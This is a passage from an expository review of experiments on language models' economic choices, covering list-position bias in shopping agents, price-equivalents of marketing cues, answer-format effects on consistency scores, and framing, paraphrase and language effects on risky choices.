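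Mentioning price sensitivity worked much better, mostly because it made the agents respond far more to price. GPT-4.1's price weight went from −1.586 to −9.243. The top-row weights also shrank, but were still about 0.6 for both Claude and GPT-4.1. When a user states a clear criterion, the model sees larger differences between the products, so position decides fewer purchases.

Position still affected choices when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of eight products, in the format that shops use to exchange data with software, so the screenshot was not the cause. If the products were identical, Claude was predicted to choose the first 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, while Gemini favoured third. Telling the agents to ignore position reduced Claude's first-place weight only from 2.01 to 1.95, and GPT-4.1's from 1.08 to 0.74. With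 the added remark about price, GPT-4.1 no longer favoured first place, but Claude's weight was still 1.15.

### The price-equivalent of a cue

A cue is a feature of a product's presentation that makes an agent more likely to choose it, such as a "best-seller" claim or a place at the top of the list. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the strength of a cue by raising the price of the product that carries it. The cue's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the agent chooses that product only half the time.

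Each trial showed two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same rating, specifications and starting price, and the model replied "Left" or "Right". One description ended with an extra sentence. The researchers raised that product's price in steps from 0 to 26%, and placed it first in half the trials at every step.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It still chose them more than half the time at a 12% premium, but less than half the time at 18%. Linear interpolation puts the even split at a premium of 12.9%, so the sentence offsets a price difference of about $17 on a $130 pair.

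Choice rates at equal prices would not have shown this difference in strength. Agents chose the product with the sentence "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of equal-price trials, almost as often, but the sentence's effect was equivalent to a price difference of only 1.6%.

GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of all 14,976 headphone trials, and in about 65% of those where the cue was worth less than 3%. These averages are not higher because price or a strong cue decided most trials. If position-driven choices always went to the first product and the other choices split evenly, position decided about 13% of all trials and 30% of those with weak cues.

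The researchers also measured the effect of being listed first in terms of price, using two identical products with no added sentence. At equal prices, every model almost always chose the first product. The researchers then raised that product's price.

| Model | Price-equivalent of first place | Chose the dearer product at +10% | Chose the dearer product at +80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1% | 0% |
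| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 35% | 21% |
| Nova Micro | 80% or more | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 80% or more | 50% | 42% |

For the first two models in the table, position did little more than break ties, and a small price difference outweighed it. Llama 3.1 (8B) chose the first product in about 97% of trials and hardly reacted to price.

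The two Claude models had favoured the second option in the experiments with early and late payoffs, so the direction of a model's position bias in one task does not predict its direction in another.

The price-equivalent of list position was 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 among identical products, but 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 among the mock shop's eight different products. The models and layouts differ, but so does the role of price in the choice. A price-equivalent is the effect of position divided by the agent's sensitivity to price. Most models react sharply to price when it is the only difference between products. When brand, rating and reviews also differ, it takes a much larger price increase to offset the same position effect. Claude Sonnet 4's near-perfect score in finding a 1% discount among identical listings supports this explanation. The price-equivalent therefore depends on the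 products being compared, and a seller with distinctive products should expect one closer to the mock-shop result.

Position had a much stronger effect when Buecheler and colleagues showed the two products as a single image. The model chose the first product in 100% of trials at equal prices, and in 78% to 89% when prices differed by 5% to 30%. The share was 78% at the 30% gap, although the first product was the cheaper one in only half of those trials. When the first product cost 30% more, the model must therefore have chosen it at least 56% of the time.

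### Why a pooled share of one half is not indifference

When the order of two products is counterbalanced and the results are pooled, each product can get half the purchases either because the agent values both equally or because it always picks the first one listed. The same is true of counterbalanced choices between sums of money.

Changing the price can help show whether an agent uses list position only to break ties. When two identical products had the same price, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (8B) both chose each product half the time. When one cost 2% more, GPT-4o chose it in only 2% of trials, while Llama 3.1 (8B) still chose it in 50%. GPT-4o had used position to break a tie, but Llama 3.1 (8B) followed position even when the prices differed.

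Pooling trials from both orders can also make a clear preference look weak. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 (70B) chose between product descriptions it had written and human-written ones. Order alone decided 72% of the comparisons. The model's own descriptions won 63% of all trials, but 83% of the comparisons in which it made the same choice in both orders.

The price-equivalent of a cue also depends on list position. For GPT-4o, the low-stock sentence was worth 6.1% when its product was listed first and 0.9% when it was listed second. The pooled value was 1.6%, well below the 3.5% average of those two figures, because the researchers average the two choice curves and then find where the averaged curve crosses one half. They therefore describe the pooled value as a summary of behaviour under balanced orders, which may not match the strength of the cue in either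 order.

### When following position could be sensible

Real shops usually rank products by relevance or past sales rather than in random order, so a place near the top can carry information that the listing lacks. A coherent buyer would therefore give position some weight. If products in the top row were twice as likely to suit the customer as similar products below, the right weight for the top row in the choice model would be ln 2, or 0.69. Claude's weight of 1.224 would be right only if they were 3.4 times as likely.

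Rank can't justify the purchases, because the mock shop ordered its products at random and a place in the top row predicted nothing about the product. The agents may still have been reasonable to rely on position, since nobody told them that the order was random. But other results are hard to explain as sensible inference from rank. Agents told to ignore position had no reason to keep using it. Claude favoured the middle columns and GPT-4.1 the first, although both saw the same kind of page. Gemini's preferred row changed after a model update, with no change in how the shop ordered its products.

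List position also affects people's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and the people favoured early positions more than most of the models did. Another part of the experiment sorted the songs by popularity, which made it hard to tell whether a choice followed the recommendation counts or the song's position. Purchase records from real shops have the same problem, which is why the randomized experiments are useful.

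### What sellers and platforms could gain

A better position lets a seller sell more at the same price or charge more without losing sales. In the mock shop's choice model, moving one of eight identical products from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row raises its share of Claude's purchases from about 5% to 27%. But the best position depends on the agent, so a seller who pays for the top left corner would sell well to GPT-4.1 and poorly to Claude.

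A platform can sell these positions. All three agents penalized the "Sponsored" label, but the better position often outweighed the penalty. Suppose each agent buys a product in the bottom row 10% of the time. If the seller pays to move it to the top row with a sponsored label, the estimates imply that its share would rise to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only 11% with Gemini.

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which a platform and six sellers learn to profit from such biases. The platform chose how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products, and the sellers chose how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. When both sides learned, consumer surplus (the quality of the purchased product minus its price) was 37% lower than under honest ranking by quality. Affonso calls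 this vertical tacit collusion because the two sides harm consumers together without any agreement. The sellers' tactics hurt consumers only when the platform ranked entirely by payment.

The simulation contained no language model and assumed position effects instead of measuring them. Affonso gave every product in the top three places a bonus of 0.90 and the first product another 0.40. Under his weights, quality and price together separate the best product from the worst by only about 0.05, so first place was bound to outweigh both. The real agents in the mock shop responded much more to quality, and an extra 0.1 stars alone was worth 0.5 to 0.8. Affonso based the size of the position effect partly on the mock-shop study, citing a split of 77% to 23% between the top and bottom halves for all three models. That study's published weights imply this split for Claude, but 74% to 26% for GPT-4.1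 and only 59% to 41% for Gemini.

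## Answer format and the structure of the dialogue

Position bias can arise only when a prompt lists options. A researcher can avoid it by asking for a number instead, such as how many of 100 points to invest in an asset. But writing a number is a different task from picking an entry in a list, and a model's answers may differ for that reason alone. Researchers make four decisions of this kind:

- Free number or listed options. To write a number, the model has to come up with an amount itself. With a list, it only has to compare amounts that the researcher chose, and it can't give an answer that the list omits.
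- One question at a time or all at once. In a multi-turn dialogue, the model answers one question and then receives the next one along with the conversation so far. In a single-turn dialogue, one prompt contains every question and the model writes all its answers in one reply.
- Choice or valuation. A choice between two options requires only a ranking. A valuation requires an amount, such as the sure payment that the chooser likes exactly as much as a gamble.
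- Immediate answer or answer after reasoning. A model that answers immediately has only the prompt to go on. A model that reasons first can also use the calculations it has written out.

A coherent chooser that can do the arithmetic should reveal the same preferences in all of these formats, as long as the list includes the answer it would have given without one.

### Asking 25 questions separately or together

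Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of two of these decisions in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They used the risk and social budget tasks from the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 and ran 100 simulations of 25 choices each per condition. They tested four conversational models, which developers tune for direct dialogue without training them in extended reasoning. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B).

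In the baseline condition, the model answered one question at a time and wrote the number of points for each asset or person. The answer format allowed no comments, so the model couldn't reason in writing before answering. One variation put all 25 questions in a single prompt. Another listed 21 possible allocations in steps of 5 points. The table gives the mean CCEI.

| Model and domain | One at a time, free number | All at once | List of 21 |
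|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed by at most 0.006, while those of the two small models fell under both variations. In comparable experiments with people, the mean CCEI ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. Llama's score for social choices was just above the human range when the questions were asked one at a time and far below it when they were asked together.

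Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives the model less support for reasoning in sequence. A small model might also lose track of which prices belong to which answer, which would make its choices look inconsistent even if its preferences were stable. In the baseline, by contrast, the model sees its earlier answers and could continue their pattern, which would raise its score even without stable preferences. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would test this, but neither condition did so.

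The effect of the list is also hard to isolate. The wording of the question changed along with the format, from "What is your allocation?" to "Which is the best?" The list always started with everything in asset B and ended with everything in asset A, so a preference for early entries would look like a preference for asset B. The CCEI can't detect such a preference, because a model that always took the first entry would score 1.

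Even the size of the numbers affected one model. When Wang and colleagues multiplied all returns by 1,000, which left relative prices unchanged, Qwen's risk score fell from 0.980 to 0.802.

### What the sensitivity score counts

Wang and colleagues gave each variation a sensitivity score, the share of its comparisons with the baseline that showed a statistically significant shift. They used a 5% threshold and corrected for the number of tests. Six of the single prompt's eight comparisons (four models in two domains) were significant, so it scored 75%.

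The problem looks more widespread from this number than from the CCEI values. Two of the six shifts were increases of 0.006 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for DeepSeek-V3, and each counted as much as Qwen's fall of 0.241. Both increases are smaller than 0.01, the smallest difference the researchers wanted to detect when they planned their sample size.

A count of significant tests is not an effect size, because significance also depends on how much the results vary and how many there are. If each condition has n simulations with a standard deviation of s, a shift d is significant, before any correction, when roughly

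|d| > 1.96 × s × √(2/n)

With 100 simulations, the threshold is 0.28s, where s measures the spread of a model's answers. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, s is very small, so even a trivial shift exceeds the threshold. With 10,000 simulations, the threshold would fall to 0.028s, and the sensitivity score could rise even if the models behaved as before. The size of each shift, with its margin of error, is more informative than this score.

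### Consistency can survive when preferences change

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of listing the options in four behavioural games. In the dictator game, the model divides $100 with another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the division, which leaves both with nothing. The model plays each role in turn. In the public goods game, it decides how much of $20 to contribute to a project that benefits a group of four. In the bomb risk game, it chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a dollar for each, but loses everything if one of the opened boxes contains a bomb.

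Because the ultimatum game has two roles, each of the four models faced five decisions. Listing 21 options instead of letting the model give any number significantly changed the average answer in 11 of the 20 comparisons. The changes occurred in all four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whose CCEI had barely changed when the options were listed.

As with two wordings of a prompt, a high CCEI in two formats doesn't show that both measure the same preference. The games support this only indirectly. Each requires a single decision, so they provide no CCEI, and a model might react to lists in games but not in budget tasks. A more direct test would estimate risk aversion and generosity from the budget choices in each format.

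Some of the changes may come from which answers the list included. As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 in all 100 baseline runs. The list included $0 and $5 but not $1, so the model had to change its answer. Rounding can't explain all the changes, since rounding to the nearest $5 moves a whole-dollar answer by at most $2. Wang and colleagues' chart of the shifts has scales extending to $16 in the dictator game and 30 boxes in the bomb risk game, which suggests that some shifts were much larger. In the public goods game, the list included every whole-dollar amount, so rounding should have had little effect.

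### Choices and valuations in people

People also seem to reveal different preferences in different formats. In 1971, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They also asked how much each bet was worth. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher value on the riskier one, a pattern known as preference reversal.

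Later experiments compared single choices with price lists. A price list is a series of choices, usually between a gamble and a sure payment that rises from row to row. The row where people switch shows how much they value the gamble. More people take the safer option when a choice stands alone than when the same choice is one row of a list.

Many psychologists conclude that people have no stable preferences and construct their preferences during the task. Some economists conclude instead that one of the methods is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences could also produce the pattern if choices and valuations contain different amounts of random error.

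In their model, a person values a gamble at y*, but random error shifts this value each time the person answers. For a sure payment of y, the probabilities are

P(chooses the sure payment) = F_c(y − y*)

P(states a value below y) = F_v(y − y*)

F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the errors in choices and in valuations. Suppose a gamble is worth $10 to someone, and the alternative is $8 for sure. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $1 in valuations, the person takes the $8 in 31% of choices but states a value below $8 in only 2% of valuations. The choices look more risk averse than the valuations, although the preference is the same.

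O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two more recent papers. Choices looked more risk averse than valuations in 70% to 80% of them. But even under strong assumptions about the errors, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the more recent ones were significantly inconsistent with stable preferences.

This test has little power, however. In the second group of experiments, the same people made both choices and valuations, which allowed a stricter test that assumed normally distributed errors. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choices were more risk averse in about half of the groupings, and valuations in the other half. Human preferences therefore seem to depend on the format, but not in the uniform way that the earlier literature described. The rejections could also mean that the errors are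 not normally distributed.

If errors are symmetric, a chooser with stable preferences must pick the same option more than half the time in both tasks. This is easier to test in language models than in people, because experimenters can ask a model the same question hundreds of times but rarely ask one person often enough. They would first have to counterbalance the order of the options so that position bias doesn't favour either one.

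### Choices, price lists and stated values in language models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had recent models choose between a gamble and a sure payment. The gamble paid 20 game tokens or nothing, with equal chances, and the sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens across eleven choices. The researchers presented these choices either together, as a price list, or in separate conversations. They also varied the order of the two options and the response format (multiple choice, structured data or free text). They then estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it would choose as often as the gamble. The table shows the largest difference in the certainty equivalent, in game tokens, that each of these variations produced.

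| Model | Together or separately | Option order | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models when the format changed. Switching between presenting the choices together and presenting them separately changed its certainty equivalent by about 15% of the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens, while the other three models barely reacted. The paper's text calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but larger numbers on its measure mean larger differences.

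Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the expected value of each option and choose the larger. The calculation doesn't depend on the format, so a model that does it should answer similarly in every format. This stability may not carry over to decisions that no calculation can settle, such as how much to give a stranger.

Valuations can also be inconsistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one question, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In another, they showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the offers.

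Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $350 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for one that costs $400. The first flight leaves the user $50 better off and the second $100, so the second could cost $50 more before the user became indifferent. If the model says $20 when asked directly for this difference, its answers disagree by $30. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind, particularly between the two types of question. They compared averages over repeated answers, so random error with a mean of zero can't explain the gaps. The comparison assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever the item costs, which may be wrong for someone on a tight budget.

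Researchers can instead infer willingness to pay from a model's choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) did this with choices between hotel rooms, but the smaller models it tested often showed a strong order bias, which makes estimates from their choices less reliable.

*PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, examined whether format changes the ranking of models by willingness to pay. The six models normally answered with a single letter. Changing how the prompt presented the options or adding a mild client persona left the ranking close to the original, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, the correlation could be as low as 0.60. With only six models, a random ordering would match the original at least that well about one time in eight, so the evidence that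 the ranking stays similar when models reason first is weak. The dollar amounts also changed with the format, so a willingness to pay measured in one format may be wrong for another even if the ranking is the same.

### Recommended practices

Wang and colleagues recommend seven practices for economic experiments on language models:

1. Use the default temperature and fix the random seed, the number that determines the random draws.
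2. Assign no persona unless the research question requires one.
3. Describe payment as in experiments with people.
4. Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
5. Ask one question at a time.
6. Let the model answer freely whenever feasible.
7. Report the share of invalid answers.

These practices would make studies easier to compare with one another and with human experiments. Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, two used only free answers, one used only listed options and nine used both. Only four reported how many answers were invalid. Researchers usually discard refusals and malformed replies and keep asking until they have enough valid ones, so if a format produces many refusals, the remaining answers may not be typical of the model.

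The advice to ask for free answers and one question at a time is less suitable for predicting behaviour elsewhere. It rests partly on the finding that small models are more consistent in these formats, but a more consistent format isn't necessarily closer to how people use the model. A shopping agent, for example, chooses from a list. A single format may also not be enough to describe a model's preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen choice tasks, including price lists and budgets, because no single task can identify all the preferences it aims to measure.

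## Wording, framing and the way outcomes are described

Researchers can describe the same offer in different words or in another language. They can also change a prospect (a set of payoffs and their probabilities) to involve losses instead of gains, or show a record of past payoffs instead of stating the probabilities. Only some of these changes leave the facts the same.

### Paraphrase

A paraphrase that keeps every amount and condition adds no information about the options, so it gives a coherent chooser no reason to answer differently. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured how much models react to such paraphrases. They had six models act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. In the main scenario, the user has arrived at a prepaid appointment, has no other plans that day, and can get a partial refund by waiting another hour. The model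 answers "Yes" or "No" to offers between €0.10 and €1,000. Its price for the hour is the amount it accepts half the time.

| Model | Original prompt | First person | Reasoning before answering | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
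| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

In the first-person version, the user describes the same situation and opens with "Hi, can you help me make this decision?" The user is now asking for advice instead of delegating the decision. Gemini's price became six times as high and GPT-4o's half as high, which such a small change of role hardly justifies. Buchanan and Foster found similarly important shifts in risk aversion, where two rewordings cut one model's estimate by more than half.

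Cedro and colleagues also found one case where changing a single space made Gemini 2.0 Flash reject an offer it had accepted, even at temperature 0. At that setting the model always gives the more likely answer, so a tiny change in the prompt can flip the decision if accepting and rejecting were almost equally likely. One such case doesn't show how often a stray space changes a decision.

The specific numbers in an offer can also affect choices in odd ways. DeepSeek-V3 tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting but accepted neighbouring sums. Most of the models also refused money for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, some said they suspected a trick, as a coherent assistant might when offered free money. Suspicion can't explain an aversion to round numbers, however. Both patterns weakened when the models reasoned before answering.

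Even simpler substitutions made older models perform worse. Route Fifty's *Don't bet with ChatGPT* (2023) describes an early experiment in which a model learned to make fairly rational bets on coins from a few worked examples. When the researchers replaced the coins with cards or dice, its performance dropped by more than 25%, though it stayed above chance.

### Language

Translating an offer doesn't change its terms, but the language may be a clue to where the user lives. An hour of waiting might be worth more in a country with high wages, so a coherent assistant could somewhat adjust the price it puts on that hour.

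The adjustments in the table are too large and too irregular for differences in the cost of living to explain them, and Cedro and colleagues also doubt this explanation. Llama's price rose more than sixfold in French but less than twofold in Dutch. In Chinese, it refused every offer up to €1,000, although it had accepted about €1 in English. Mixtral's price went from about €8 to over €1,000 in both Dutch and Chinese. Claude and GPT-4o, however, accepted less in Chinese than in English.

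A price above €1,000 could mean that the model puts an enormous value on an hour, or that it is failing to handle the question in that language. In either case the model answers "No" to every offer, so the yes-or-no answers can't distinguish the two. These refusals also dominate the averages. The mean price across the six models was €335.94 in Chinese and €4.56 in English. Without Llama and Mixtral, it was lower in Chinese (€3.92) than in English (€4.61).

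Stability across English prompts did not predict stability across languages. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in all seven English variations, including those that specified the user's gender or the type of appointment. Some of those variations carry information that could justify a different price. Mixtral's price rose to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor, and a coherent assistant might well be more reluctant to postpone that kind of appointment.

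Goli and Singh (2024), whom Cedro and colleagues cite, found that GPT-4 discounted future money more heavily than people did. But a discount rate, which measures patience, may also change with the language of the prompt.

### Order and wording in three pairs of prospects

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how reasoning models and conversational models make risky choices. They tested 20 models: seven commercial, seven with published weights, and six intermediate training stages of the open model family Olmo 3. They also gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States. Every question came from one of three pairs.

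| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The researchers presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. They also replaced the stated probabilities with records of past payoffs. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times each at temperature 1.

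Let p(x) be the share of answers that pick option A in version x of a question. Ge and colleagues define

order or prompt consistency = 1 − average of (highest p − lowest p)

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

The highest and lowest p come from the two orders for order consistency, and from the three requests for prompt consistency. If a model picks option A 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the difference is 0.5, and a model that behaved this way throughout would score 0.5.

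Reasoning models scored close to 1 for order and barely reacted to framing or to requests for an explanation. Conversational models reacted strongly to all three. People were closer to the reasoning models on order and framing.

Chance could explain part of the conversational models' lower scores. A chooser that picked each option with probability one half in every version, unaffected by order or wording, would score about 0.82 for order and 0.73 for prompts, because with ten answers per version the shares would still differ by chance. Most models in the study were more decisive than this, which limits the problem, but conversational models were the less decisive group.

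The choice of pairs probably matters more. The expected payoffs in pair 1 differ by only about 1%, and position bias is strongest when preferences are weak. A wider set of pairs with clearer differences might show smaller order effects.

### Reasoning models and the risk-neutral benchmark

Ge and colleagues compared choosers by correlating the choosers' values of p across all versions of the questions. They included an imaginary chooser, *economicus*, that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations with *economicus* between 0.86 and 1. Those for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 0.5. Correlations within each group were above 0.8, while those between the groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

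The split between reasoning and conversational models remained when the researchers repeated the test on eight models with three opening phrases, such as "Here are" and "Please consider". Reasoning models correlated with one another at 0.91 on average, and with conversational models at 0.31.

People's choices correlated only 0.14 with *economicus*, largely because the researchers had selected pairs on which people depart from expected payoffs. No frontier model's correlation with people exceeded 0.42.

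The *economicus* benchmark is risk neutral, so a model with stable but risk-averse preferences will not match it, even though its choices are coherent. A model that calculates expected payoffs and picks the larger one will match the benchmark and automatically score 1 on all three consistency measures. The study therefore gives good evidence that reasoning models calculate, but it can't show whether they would be equally stable in choices where no calculation gives the answer.

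### Gains and losses

The frame measure has a further problem, because turning a gain into a loss changes the outcomes as well as their description. A researcher could keep the outcomes the same by giving the chooser 5,000 and then offering a choice between losing 1,500 for certain and losing all 5,000 with probability 0.20. The final amounts would match those in pair 2, so invariance would require the same choice. Ge and colleagues instead offered a choice between losing 5,000 with probability 0.80 and losing 3,500 for certain, and neither option could leave the chooser richer than before.

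Their formula also requires the choice to reverse, so someone who picks option A for gains must pick option B for losses. A risk-neutral chooser does this, since the option with the larger expected gain also has the larger expected loss, but a risk-averse chooser may not. For example, an extremely risk-averse chooser who maximizes the expected value of u(x) = −exp(−0.1x) picks option B in all six questions with stated probabilities. This chooser is coherent and ignores both order and wording, but has a frame consistency of 0 and agrees with *economicus* in only three of the six questions.

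Many people take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss, as prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, describes. A person with this well-known bias gets a perfect score on pair 2. The finding that people were more consistent across frames than conversational models may partly reflect this bias, so it is weak evidence about who obeys invariance.

The subject matter also affects how strongly models react to framing. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found much larger framing effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones, other things being equal. A framing effect measured with abstract lotteries may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect in more specific decisions.

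### Stated probabilities and records of past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience than when they read its probabilities. To test models for a similar gap, Ge and colleagues replaced each gamble's description with a record of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from the same gamble.

A record doesn't carry the same information as a description. Option A in pair 3 pays 7 with probability 0.10, so about 12% of records with 20 draws contain no payment. In pair 1, the averages of two such records would put the options in the wrong order almost half the time. A coherent chooser who relies on the record can therefore choose differently from one who knows the probabilities.

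When given records, every frontier model moved away from *economicus* and towards the human answers. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and largest for the conversational models. People moved closer to *economicus*, which accounts for some of the increased similarity between people and models.

The researchers also fitted a choice rule with a decisiveness parameter, which converts differences in utility into log-odds, as κ did in the rule with a position term. They limited the parameter to values between 0.01, where choices are practically random, and 1,000, where the chooser almost always takes the option with the higher utility.

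| Chooser | Stated probabilities, gains | Stated probabilities, losses | Records, gains | Records, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
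| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

The broad contrast in the table is more reliable than the individual values. Three pairs are too few to determine a utility function, particularly for a model that nearly always picks the higher expected payoff. For GPT-5.1, the paper gives a utility curvature of 0.87, which means mild risk aversion over gains, but a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which means risk seeking. Either kind of utility function apparently fits the model's few distinct answers, so its risk attitude remains unknown.

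Sampling error can't account for most of the gap in conversational models, because the leading reasoning models were given the same kind of records and changed much less. A more likely explanation is that a model has trouble averaging dozens of numbers unless it writes out the calculation. Text length was probably not the obstacle, since many models came closer to *economicus* with 100 payoffs than with 20.

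Ge and colleagues warn in slides about the study that a test with only stated probabilities may overstate a model's rationality. This matters in practice because an agent that picks funds or suppliers usually sees past results rather than known probabilities.

### Requests for an explanation

Asking a model to explain its choice doesn't change the facts of the problem, but it may improve the choice if the model calculates as it explains. Most models moved closer to *economicus* when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, but many moved away again when asked for a mathematical one. Both requests made Claude Haiku 4.5 less like *economicus*. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two of the open reasoning models hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models.

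Ge and colleagues suggest that asking conversational models for mathematics makes them wordier but no better at calculating. It may also matter whether the explanation comes before or after the choice. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could write the letter first, and an explanation that follows the letter can't improve the choice. In those cases, any change in the choice must come from the wording of the request. The experiment did not test whether the order made a difference.

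### Training in mathematical reasoning

The open models allow a comparison between versions from the same family. The conversational version of Qwen2.5 (7B) had decisiveness values of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, while the mathematical version had values of 1,000 and 403. Between the two versions of Qwen3 (30B), the value rose from 56 to 726 for gains and from 0.01 to 1,000 for losses. For Olmo 3 (7B), it rose from 215 to 1,000 for gains and from 121 to 1,000 for losses. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups.

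The training helped less when the models had to read records. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5, which had near-perfect results with stated probabilities, dropped to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 stayed decisive.

The conversational version of Olmo 3 started from an early stage of the reasoning version, which already chose almost exactly like a fitted utility maximizer when the probabilities were stated. Further training for direct dialogue made the choices less decisive, so exposure to mathematical reasoning was not enough to keep the behaviour. The behaviour may depend on whether a model still works through the problem before it answers, but comparing conversational and reasoning versions can't separate that effect from the effect of the training itself.

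Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested were stable under changes of format and option order, but this is only indirect evidence about wording.

### General principles and concrete cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles a model favours in general with its choices in specific cases. They wrote 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and paired each with several concrete scenarios. They estimated how often a model favoured a principle across ten paraphrases of the general question, and how often its choices in the scenarios followed the same principle. Their measure of deviation is the absolute difference between the two shares.

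The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On risk, it was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini. On reciprocity (returning favours and punishing harm), it was 0.617 and 0.288. The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

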